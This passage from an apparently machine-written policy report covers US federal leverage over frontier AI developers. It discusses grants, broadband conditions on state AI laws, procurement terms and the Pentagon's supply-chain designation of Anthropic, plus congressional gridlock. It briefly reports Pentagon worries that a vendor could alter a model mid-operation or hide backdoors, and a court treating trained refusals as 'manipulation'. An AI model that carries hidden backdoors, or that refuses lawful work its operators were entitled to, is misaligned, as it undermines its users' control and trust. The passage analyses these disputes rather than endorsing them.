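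| NSA | Intelligence; security of classified systems | No power over private developers | It can warn | Decides which models the June order covers |
| CISA | Orders to civilian agencies | Federal use | Yes | No known order against a frontier model |
| Justice Department | Criminal prosecution | Mostly use | Rarely | Told in June to give AI-assisted hacking priority |
| Energy Department | Control of nuclear weapons secrets | Answers that reveal designs; possibly release | Yes, through a court | Tests by agreement |
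| President, under the Defense Production Act | Required reports; priority contracts | Information about training and tests | Yes, but it can only collect information | Reports in 2024; order revoked in 2025 |
| President, under IEEPA | Blocking foreign transactions | Foreigners' use; foreign models sold in the US | Yes | No known order against an American model |
| FCC | Regulation of communications | Telephone calls and networks | Yes | 2024 ruling on AI voices in robocalls |
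| FDA | Review of medical products | Medical use | Yes | More than a thousand authorized devices |

No court appears to have decided whether the FTC can treat a model's dangerous abilities as an unfair practice, or whether the Defense Production Act lets the government require regular safety reports. Courts also appear not to have decided whether IEEPA covers access to a hosted model, or whether a nuclear design that a model works out for itself is legally secret. The FTC's claim to override state AI laws may reach a judge first, because a state attorney general would have strong reason to challenge it. A developer threatened with any of the other powers might prefer to settle, as Anthropic did in June.

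## What funders and government buyers can require of AI developers

Congress has given no agency clear power to license frontier models, but agencies can attach terms to the money they spend. A university, state or company that accepts federal money agrees to those terms, including some that Congress never wrote. A funder can impose terms only on those who accept its money, and frontier developers need very little federal money.

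### Research grants

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the Energy Department and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, all fund research relevant to AI safety, and their officials have wide discretion over which questions to pay for. The NSF sets the topics of its competitions and picks the winners after outside experts review the proposals. In 2023 it announced a $20 million competition for research on making learning systems safe, partly funded by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. DARPA's program managers have more freedom. Each builds a program around one technical goal, such as defending AI systems against inputs designed to fool them, and can drop teams that miss their targets. The Energy Department oversees 17 national laboratories and some of the world's fastest supercomputers, so it can also decide who uses those machines and on what terms.

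An agency could require a grantee to submit a safety plan, ask permission before a risky experiment, or give government testers access to any model it trains with grant money. But the terms have to serve the program Congress funded, and they cannot control what the grantee says outside that program. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made groups fighting AIDS with federal money adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Energy Department could therefore require a company to test a model it built with a grant, but it could not require the company to endorse the administration's views on AI.

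Biologists have worked under safety conditions like these for 50 years. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different sources. The guidelines banned some experiments and required special containment for others. From 1978, an institution that took NIH money for any recombinant DNA work had to follow the guidelines in all such work, including privately funded projects.

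Companies that took no NIH money could choose whether to follow the NIH's rules. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to take its experiments to a high-containment military laboratory in England. Genentech, a privately funded startup, avoided the strictest rules by using synthetic DNA and announced success first. Members of Congress introduced bills in 1977 to extend the rules to companies, but none became law.

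The government had the same problem in October 2014, when the White House paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It could only ask laboratories without federal money to stop too. The pause stopped 21 projects, though NIH later let ten continue. It ended in December 2017, when a special review of funding proposals replaced it. In May 2025 Trump told officials to develop a strategy for such research done without federal funding, and to propose legislation if they lacked the authority to carry out the strategy.

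These rules had considerable effect because so many of the scientists concerned depended on federal money, but frontier AI developers do not depend on it. The NSF requested about $655 million for AI in fiscal 2026, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $410 billion on capital in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). The combined budgets of the NSF, DARPA and the Energy Department's Office of Science come to only about $21 billion a year, or 5 percent of what the companies spent, and most of that money pays for work unrelated to AI.

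If the NSF refused to fund research on AI systems that improve themselves, universities would do less of it and AI companies would continue. Strict grant conditions might push some researchers into those companies. Grants are more useful for producing what auditors and regulators will need, such as reliable tests for whether a model is deceiving its developer.

The government has more leverage when it controls something companies can't easily buy, such as large sites for data centers. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal land to AI companies, on terms that included evaluating the national-security implications of models developed there. Trump revoked the order that July. A future president could restore those terms, but they would bind only companies that leased the land.

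### Broadband money and state AI laws

States depend on federal money much more than frontier developers do, and the December 2025 executive order tried to use that dependence against state AI laws. It directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" laws and, as far as federal law allows, to make states that have them ineligible for part of a $42.45 billion broadband program. The part at risk is the "non-deployment" funding, the roughly $21 billion left after states have paid to build networks.

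The Commerce Department has withheld most of this money from every state, regardless of its AI laws. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs the program, withdrew approval for all non-deployment spending in June 2025, six months before the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Non-Deployment Funds Unlikely to be Clawed Back, Experts Say* (2026). NTIA then missed a March 2026 deadline to tell states which of them were ineligible.

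On September 3, NTIA let states use some of the leftover BEAD money to connect homes and businesses that the first round had missed. A policy institute at New York Law School estimated that $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion might be available for this, according to StateScoop's *NTIA shares long-awaited update on use of leftover BEAD funds*. That would leave roughly $12 billion to $15 billion for other purposes. NTIA's guidance on those purposes will also have to name the ineligible states, as Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) explains. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that senators from both parties were still pressing for this guidance at the end of September.

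The threat has already affected some state legislatures. Missouri had $900 million at stake when Senator Joe Nicola, a Republican, proposed a bill that would always hold a person or company liable for harm caused by an AI model. "It will literally cost us $900 million," said Representative Louis Riggs, another Republican, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI BIll Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). Louisiana legislators dropped or stopped work on four bills after the governor's office told them that the White House opposed them.

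NTIA's chief of staff had said in March that the agency was targeting only a "handful" of laws that directly affect AI development. Nicola's bill might not have been one of them, but without a list, legislators could not be sure. Illinois enacted its frontier audit law this year despite the threat.

If NTIA cuts off a state's funding, it will probably have trouble in court. The Constitution lets Congress attach conditions to the money it gives states. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to withhold 5 percent of highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Court said such conditions must be clear, related to the purpose of the spending, and not coercive.

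Congress wrote the drinking-age condition itself, but the 2021 law that created the broadband program does not mention AI (McGrail 2026, *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*). The states also joined the program well before Trump signed the order. Tech Policy Press noted, about a similar idea in the administration's AI Action Plan, that states need clear notice of a condition when they receive the money, so conditions cannot be added afterward.

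The administration argues for a connection on the grounds that state AI laws would slow the growth of AI and so reduce demand for the new broadband networks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Legal Hurdles Await Trump's AI Executive Order*. This argument is weak, because almost any state law that affects online businesses could reduce demand for broadband a little.

Coercion would be harder for a state to prove. Missouri's $900 million is a one-time sum equal to about 2 percent of the state's annual budget. The Court found a condition coercive in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), where states stood to lose Medicaid money worth more than 10 percent of their annual budgets.

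House Democrats separately objected, in a March letter to NTIA, that refusing to spend money Congress has appropriated is an illegal "impoundment" (covered in Broadband Breakfast's *Roth*, 2026). NTIA can reply that the statute lets it decide which additional uses would serve the program's goals. It could also reject a state's spending plan on other grounds without mentioning AI, and the state would then have to prove that AI was the real reason.

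NTIA already uses broadband money against other state laws by making states agree not to enforce net-neutrality or price rules on participating internet providers. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that California accepted its funding in November but said it still wanted to enforce its net-neutrality law. Those rules at least concern broadband, unlike state AI laws. A state that wants to challenge the AI condition may have to wait until NTIA names that state, so the longer the agency delays, the longer the threat can put pressure on states without a judge reviewing it.

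### Federal terms for buying AI

The government can also set terms as a customer. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write contracts that stop AI vendors from training on nonpublic government data without permission and make it easier to change vendors. Agencies must also test "high-impact" AI systems before using them. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Under guidance issued that December, agencies are to ask vendors for documents such as their usage policies and summaries of how their models work.

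An agency could refuse to buy any model that CAISI had not tested. Terms like this could improve safety for everyone if a company sold the government the same model it sold the public. But a developer can make a separate version for the government, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security agencies.

Government buyers may also want fewer restrictions than the developer does. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a term allowing "any lawful use". Anthropic had been resisting that term for months.

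### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic had obtained a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms let the Pentagon use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which drew on both sides' emails, gives the fullest account of what followed.

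In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The company agreed to drop most of them but wanted assurances on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Amodei, argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very serious. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

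Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats seem hard to reconcile, because one would treat the company as too dangerous to use while the other would treat its model as essential.

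Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designations, issued in early March under two statutes, were much narrower than his announcement. They kept Anthropic out of certain Pentagon systems and contracts but did not bar defense contractors from using Claude for unrelated work.

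Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the Pentagon's written case in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the model might contain backdoors. He also complained that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days after the memo's date, he emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

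The Pentagon's underlying concern was reasonable. A commander needs to know in advance that a system will do what the law allows. According to Michael, Anthropic said in December that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits, which could be unworkable during a missile attack. The America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, argued that a company may decline the military's business but should not keep control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*).

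Anthropic's lawyer told the court that if Claude didn't meet the government's needs, the government could choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Nobody in the case disputes that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but the parties disagree about whether it may also label a supplier a security threat and make its contractors drop that supplier's products.

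### Why two courts reached different results

Anthropic challenged the two designations separately on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked one, along with Trump's order to the agencies. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend the other. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing military technology during an active conflict.

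| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Reason for the government's action | Retaliation for criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
| Decision | Designation set aside, August 27 | Designation upheld 2–1, September 25 |

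Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech, and had not given it a fair chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had backed away from its claim about backdoors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also noted that officials had kept working with Anthropic on Mythos, which would make little sense if they thought the company was a saboteur.

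Lin held that Hegseth had no authority to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. She also found no evidence that the Pentagon had considered milder measures, as the statute required. But the ruling did not restore the Pentagon's use of Claude, and the second designation remained in force. A week later, Michael said that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026).

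The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation on September 25. The second statute covers anyone who might sabotage a product, maliciously add functions the buyer does not want, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's reasons did not matter. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Katsas accepted that Lin could reasonably read the statute before her, which refers to an adversary, as requiring hostile intent.

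The judges also emphasized different facts about Anthropic's control over its models. Lin found that Anthropic could not see, change or switch off a model after delivering it, so its usage policy for the Pentagon was only a contractual promise. The Pentagon could also test each new model before using it. Katsas stressed that Anthropic could build its restrictions into a model through training, and that Claude had already refused some government requests. The Pentagon could therefore worry that a defense system using Claude might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

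Both descriptions can be true, because a company that cannot change a delivered model can still train the next one differently. But the main example of refusals in Lin's record involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked promptly with the agency to fix the problem. This example seems weak evidence that a model made for the military would fail without warning.

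The courts disagreed more directly about motive. Katsas reasoned that the Pentagon had tolerated years of Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and had kept negotiating even after Amodei published calls for limits. In his view, the Pentagon acted because the company rejected an essential contract term. That explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why Hegseth also tried to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. Lin was reviewing that wider ban, which makes her finding of retaliation easier to understand.

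Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the September ruling. She thought that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive or subversive, like the words around it, and that Congress had been worried about foreign sabotage. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a security threat.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. It also said that the Pentagon had skipped the statute's notice requirements and that the judges had ignored direct evidence of retaliation. The government opposed the request on November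 18, saying the case raised no legal questions broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

Meanwhile, contractors cannot use Claude to perform Pentagon contracts that include the ban. It is unclear whether this covers, for example, an accounting program that runs on Claude and handles both military and civilian invoices. The National Law Review expects some contractors to drop Anthropic entirely to be safe. In practice, the ban could therefore reach almost as far as the announcement that Lin held unlawful.

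### Rewarding allies and punishing critics

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year to Anthropic, so losing it was not a serious threat to the company, but losing other customers could have been. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company's reported valuation has since risen above $900 billion, so it could afford to refuse, though a small contractor that sold mainly to the military probably could not.

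Officials can also reward companies that cooperate. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a memo to employees, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic because it had not supported Trump and had supported AI regulation. The deal alone does not prove favoritism, since the Pentagon needed another supplier and OpenAI was an obvious choice. Hegseth's announcement is better evidence, because in it he accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and promised a move to a "more patriotic service".

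Researchers have less protection than Anthropic did. In 2025 the NSF canceled more than a thousand grants that no longer fit its priorities, including some on misinformation. That August, the Supreme Court issued an interim order about similar NIH cancellations. It sent researchers' claims for their money to a court that can award damages but generally cannot order an agency to restore a grant. An AI safety researcher whose findings embarrassed the administration or a company it favored might therefore lose a grant and wait years for compensation.

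The September ruling also makes it riskier for a developer to build safety restrictions into a model it sells to the government. If training a model to refuse a task counts as manipulation, the government could apply the same reasoning to a refusal to help with hacking or dangerous biology. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk because its restrictions were too strict, and in June the Commerce Department acted against Fable because its safeguards were too weak. Developers cannot easily plan for both objections when officials decide each case separately.

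Congress could reduce this problem without creating a licensing system. It could limit the second statute to hostile or deceptive conduct, as Henderson read it, and require notice before the Pentagon excludes an American company, except in a real emergency. It could also set the government's safety terms for buying AI in law, so that every supplier faced the same terms. The Pentagon could still refuse to buy a model with restrictions it disliked.

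## Do Congress's own procedures explain the delay?

Members of Congress often blame its procedures for the lack of a frontier AI law, saying that AI falls under too many committees and that leaders rarely give AI bills a vote. "It is a frustratingly slow process," Obernolte said in September, as Saxena reported. If procedure is the main obstacle, a new committee or a determined Speaker could fix it, but either would help much less if members disagree about what the law should contain.

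### Eleven bills without a floor vote

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft covered research funding, cybersecurity, school curricula and worker training as well as frontier safety. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, any of which could have held up its own part. The sponsors divided it so that each piece could go to the committee that handles its subject.

This worked very well at the committee stage. On June 25 the House Science Committee approved ten AI bills in one meeting. Most of the votes were unanimous, and the CREATE AI Act, which would make a shared national computing resource for AI researchers permanent, passed 29 to 0. House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* lists the bills amendment by amendment. The eleventh bill in Saxena's count is probably the USA Act, which deals with international technical standards.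 The House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup of H.R. 3168, H.R. 8437, and H.R. 9326* (2026) lists it on the agenda for July 21.

None of the ten bills would impose a safety duty on a frontier developer. They would mostly fund education and research or tell federal scientists to write voluntary guidance, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The most relevant bill would establish CAISI permanently in law and authorize $20 million a year for it. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment after the chairman, Brian Babin, said he did not want to endanger the bill's later progress.

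Members also agreed less than the unanimous votes suggest. Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, wanted to amend the data-center bill to cover effects on surrounding communities. She said the Republican majority threatened to pull the bill if she offered the amendment, so she did not. The office of Representative Lofgren, the committee's top Democrat, complained that Republicans had kept several Democratic priorities out of the meeting in this way.

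The frontier safety rules went to a different committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went to Energy and Commerce, with Science as a second committee for the parts in its jurisdiction. In September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing, after which he could combine the pieces into one bill for a December floor vote. Neither appears to have taken place by December 5. He still hoped to pass the summer's bill before January 3, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a Russian newspaper report of November 24. By then Trahan had published a revision that Obernolte had not accepted, and Congress faced a December 11 deadline to fund the government.

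A shortage of floor time cannot explain why the eleven easier bills stalled. Under suspension of the rules, debate on all of them would take at most seven hours and twenty minutes, and the committee votes suggest that most would have won the two-thirds vote they needed. House leaders chose to spend those hours on other things. Obernolte's plan for a combined bill suggests another reason to wait. Popular measures can help carry a controversial one, and he would have had less to offer reluctant colleagues if the easier bills had already passed.

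Some of these bills have now stalled twice. The Science Committee approved nine AI bills in September 2024, including the CREATE AI Act and a bill on AI education at the National Science Foundation, according to Axios (2024). Tech Policy Press lists a third, the LIFT AI Act, that also came back in 2026. The CREATE AI Act is the best evidence that Congress can fail to act without much disagreement. The Senate Commerce Committee had also approved it in the summer of 2024, as FedScoop's *Senate Commerce Committee advances several bills on AI* reported, and nobody on the House committee opposed it in 2026.

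### Which committee should handle AI?

Three House bills would let the federal government restrict a frontier model, and no committee has all three. The FRONTIER Act relies on the Commerce Department and the AI Kill Switch Act on Homeland Security. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would require the NSA to review models before release, normally within 30 days. That bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. At present, the House leadership would have to choose among the three agencies.

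Other committees keep adding their own bills. The Homeland Security Committee announced four on AI and cyberattacks in November, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. EIN Presswire's *Committee Cliff Notes* (2026) records that the Education and Workforce Committee took up a bill on AI literacy in schools on July 21. The Science Committee had approved a bill on much the same subject less than a month earlier.

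Several Democratic senators want a new committee to coordinate this work. Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked for one on September 9, and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico followed on September 24. Luján argues that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). His committee would hold hearings and recommend policy, but would "complement, not displace" the existing committees.

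After the election, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado used the contest for Democratic leader to press for a select committee on AI. He withheld his endorsement and sent the proposal to both candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. Van Hollen said he supported the idea and that "we need a joint committee", which would include members of both chambers. Ted Cruz, who chairs Senate Commerce until January, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense" (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). Ron Wyden, the incoming Finance chairman, was cautious and wanted to see the specifics, including which topics the committee would cover.

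Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had declined to rule out a select committee in the House. But in November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader on December 1. He has not taken a position on a select committee, but his office said he was preparing an AI agenda with the incoming committee heads, which suggests that he will leave AI to their committees.

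These chairs have a good reason to resist. David King's *Turf Wars* (1997) found that House committees get much of their jurisdiction from precedent. When a bill on a new subject arrives, the House parliamentarian advises which committee should get it, and later bills on that subject tend to go to the same committee. A chair who lets another committee handle the first major AI law may lose jurisdiction over AI for decades.

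House Democrats faced this problem after winning the House in 2006. Speaker Nancy Pelosi planned a select committee on global warming. John Dingell, the incoming chairman of Energy and Commerce, objected, and the House created the committee in 2007 without the power to write legislation. The select committee held hearings for four years, but Energy and Commerce wrote the 2009 climate bill. The House passed that bill 219 to 212, but the Senate never voted on it.

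A select committee with real power can do more. In 1977 Speaker Tip O'Neill sent President Carter's energy plan to several committees with a deadline, then had a temporary committee combine their work into one bill. The House passed the bill in August, less than four months after Carter proposed the plan. This solved the problem of overlapping committees in the House, but O'Neill had no control over the Senate, where members disagreed with much of the plan. A weaker version did not become law until November 1978.

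The AI proposals mostly resemble Pelosi's committee more than O'Neill's. Congress has already had plenty of groups that study AI but don't write laws on it. In 2023 Schumer held nine closed forums, and the report that followed recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years, but Congress did little in response, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. House Democrats set up their own AI commission in December 2025, with the top Democrats on Science and on Energy and Commerce as ex officio co-chairs (Office of Rep. Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025)). Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* notes that such groups have produced little beyond basic proposals and road maps.

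*The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) attributes part of the earlier failure to secrecy, arguing that without public hearings neither voters nor reporters understood the need to act. Public hearings are worth holding, but openness has not been enough. Obernolte and Trahan published their whole draft and invited comments, but the leaders of the Democrats' commission rejected it within hours.

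### The cancelled Senate markup

Cruz said he cancelled his committee's summer markup to focus on child safety, according to Stan. No rule required him to put the decision to a vote.

In 2024, when Cruz was the committee's top Republican, he condemned several of the nine AI bills before it as over-regulation, but the committee, then chaired by Maria Cantwell, approved all nine. His opinion mattered far more once he became chairman, because he could then decide whether the committee met.

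However, a July markup might not have achieved much on frontier safety, since Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune still disagreed in September. A chairman who schedules a vote before his negotiators agree risks losing it, so their disagreement may have been partly why the markup was canceled.

### How other technology bills fared

Most bills fail, so any one failure needs little explanation. In the Congress of 2023–24, members introduced more than 16,000 bills and joint resolutions, and 274 of them, less than 2 percent, became law. The true success rate is higher because leaders often copy a bill's text into a larger one. Andreu Casas, Matthew Denny and John Wilkerson found in *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020) that more Senate bills became law inside House bills than on their own. The FRONTIER Act may have a more realistic chance as part of another bill than in a separate vote.

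A comparison with bills that had serious support is more useful than the overall rate.

| Bill | How far it got | Main dispute or reason for success |
|---|---|---|
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act, 2022 | House committee, 53–2 | Preemption of California's privacy law; enforcement |
| American Privacy Rights Act, 2024 | House subcommittee; leaders' opposition ended the full markup | Private lawsuits; civil rights; preemption |
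| Kids Online Safety Act | Senate, 91–3, in 2024 | Free speech; later, preemption and enforcement |
| TikTok divestment law, 2024 | Law 50 days after introduction | Broad agreement on a foreign threat |
| Take It Down Act, 2025 | Law; House vote of 409–2 | Narrow purpose; little conflict with state law |

The 2022 privacy bill is the closest parallel to the FRONTIER Act. It offered national rules in exchange for overriding state ones, and the Energy and Commerce Committee approved it with only two votes against. Speaker Pelosi then said it did not guarantee the same protections as California's law, and she never brought it to the floor. Cantwell, who chaired Senate Commerce, thought its enforcement was too weak. The bill might well have passed the House, but Pelosi and Cantwell were each in a position to block it.

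Cantwell helped write the 2024 version, so one of those obstacles was gone. But House Republican leaders objected, especially to letting individuals sue companies, and the committee's chair cancelled the markup minutes before it was due to begin. Civil rights groups had also turned against the bill after its sponsors removed protections against discrimination. With Cantwell's support, the bill faced different opponents, but its sponsors still could not satisfy everyone with the power to block it.

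The Kids Online Safety Act would require online platforms to take reasonable care to protect children from certain harms. The Senate passed it overwhelmingly in July 2024 and a House committee approved a modified version, but House leaders had free-speech concerns and held no floor vote. The bill returned in the next Congress, where *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that it exposed partisan disagreement over preemption and enforcement. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup Recap* confirms that the bill again cleared a House committee, but the parties still have to agree on what it should do.

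The Take It Down Act shows that technology bills can pass under the same rules. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-made ones, without their consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed it in December 2024, too late for the House to act, so the sponsors had to start again. The Senate passed it again in February 2025, the House followed in April, and Trump signed it in May. Its sponsors, Cruz and Klobuchar, are now negotiating over frontier models. Melania Trump's campaign for the bill helped, but few members of either party objected to its main purpose.

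The TikTok law moved even faster once leaders attached it to a foreign aid package. Congress may soon use the same method to limit AI chip exports. After the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Speaker Mike Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding such limits to this year's defense bill. When party leaders agree, they can bring several committees' proposals to a vote within weeks.

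### What political scientists have found

Research on overlapping committees gives some support to the institutional explanation. Roger Davidson, Walter Oleszek and Thomas Kephart found in *One Bill, Many Committees* (1988) that House bills sent to several committees were less likely to leave committee and to pass than bills sent to one. However, bills on complicated or contested subjects are more likely to go to several committees, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the procedure from the difficulty of the subject. The House has since required the Speaker to name a lead committee, which should have reduced the problem.

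The evidence on leaders' control of the agenda is stronger. In *Setting the Agenda* (2005), Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins examined House votes going back to the 1870s. Typically, fewer than 5 percent of final votes passed a bill that most of the majority party opposed. Bills passed despite opposition from most of the minority party far more often. Cox and McCubbins concluded that the majority's leaders keep bills off the floor if they would divide the party.

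Keith Krehbiel objected in *Partisan Roll Rates in a Nonpartisan Legislature* (2007) that the larger party's members will usually be on the winning side even if its leaders control nothing, so a low rate of defeats could simply reflect what members want. His earlier *Pivotal Politics* (1998) explains gridlock without powerful party leaders. In that theory, an existing policy survives whenever the members whose votes are needed to overcome a filibuster or a veto prefer it to the proposed change.

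Cox, McCubbins and Thad Kousser answered with a better test in *Party Power or Preferences?* (2010). In 1988 Colorado's voters amended the state constitution to guarantee every bill a committee vote and stop party leaders from keeping approved bills off the floor. Afterward, the majority party lost more often on bills its members opposed. Leaders' control therefore had an effect of its own, at least in a state legislature. A similar rule in Congress would probably have produced votes on the 2022 privacy bill and on this year's eleven AI bills.

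Other studies give more weight to disagreement. Sarah Binder used *New York Times* editorials to list the important issues before each Congress since 1947, then counted how many produced no law. Gridlock rose with party polarization and with the distance between House and Senate views. In 2011–12, Congress failed to act on nearly three-quarters of the most prominent issues. *The Limits of Party* (2020), by James Curry and Frances Lee, tracks the priorities that majority leaders announced between 1985 and 2018. The majority failed on about half of them, often because its own members could not agree.

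### Procedure and disagreement together

The institutional explanation accounts for the delay to the eleven easier bills much better than for the lack of a frontier safety law. House members barely disputed the contents of those bills, yet the leaders never scheduled them. Splitting the June draft, however, removed most of the jurisdictional difficulty for the FRONTIER Act, leaving it with two House committees, one clearly in the lead. Its sponsors then disagreed about state law, an issue that had also helped defeat the 2022 privacy bill.

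Procedure still matters to that dispute because it determines whose objections count. A majority of the House might accept either version of the FRONTIER Act, but nobody can know without a vote. Saxena reports that in September, Representative Sam Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. Members can force a vote over the Speaker's objection by collecting 218 signatures on a discharge petition, as they did in November 2025 for a bill on the Jeffrey Epstein files. The 107 Democrats were about half the number needed, and agreeing on one text is much harder than asking for safeguards.

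The new Congress will provide a better test, although Republicans have already controlled both houses and the presidency since January 2025 without passing a frontier AI law. Unified control may matter less than people expect. In *Divided We Govern* (1991), David Mayhew counted 267 important laws passed between 1946 and 1990. The average was 12.8 per Congress when one party held Congress and the presidency, and 11.7 when control was divided.

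If overlapping committees are the main obstacle, Democratic chairs will spend much of 2027 producing rival bills, as Republican chairs have done. A single lead committee and a deadline from Jeffries should then speed things up considerably. If leaders' control of the agenda matters more, a Democratic House will probably vote quickly on a federal minimum, which Lieu and other leading Democrats favor, and ignore bills that would stop states from doing more. In that case, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would get no vote even if many members of both parties supported it.

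If disagreement over substance is the main obstacle, a bill could pass the House by the spring and still not become law, because enough senators or the president would object to its contents. The Associated Press expects Democrats to struggle, partly because Trump has resisted anything that might hold back the industry. The eleven easier bills would help distinguish these explanations. If Jeffries brings them up early and both chambers pass them easily while the frontier bill stalls in the Senate, then Johnson's choices delayed the eleven bills and disagreement is holding back the frontier bill.

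## Do lobbying money, public opinion and incidents move votes?

Pressure from industry money, public opinion and AI incidents all grew in 2026, but Congress passed no frontier AI law. Critics of the industry say its money keeps Congress from regulating it, while supporters of a law hope that worried voters or a frightening incident will push members to act. Incidents seem to have changed more minds in Washington than money or polls did, but mostly among officials who could act without a vote in Congress.

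### What lobbying buys

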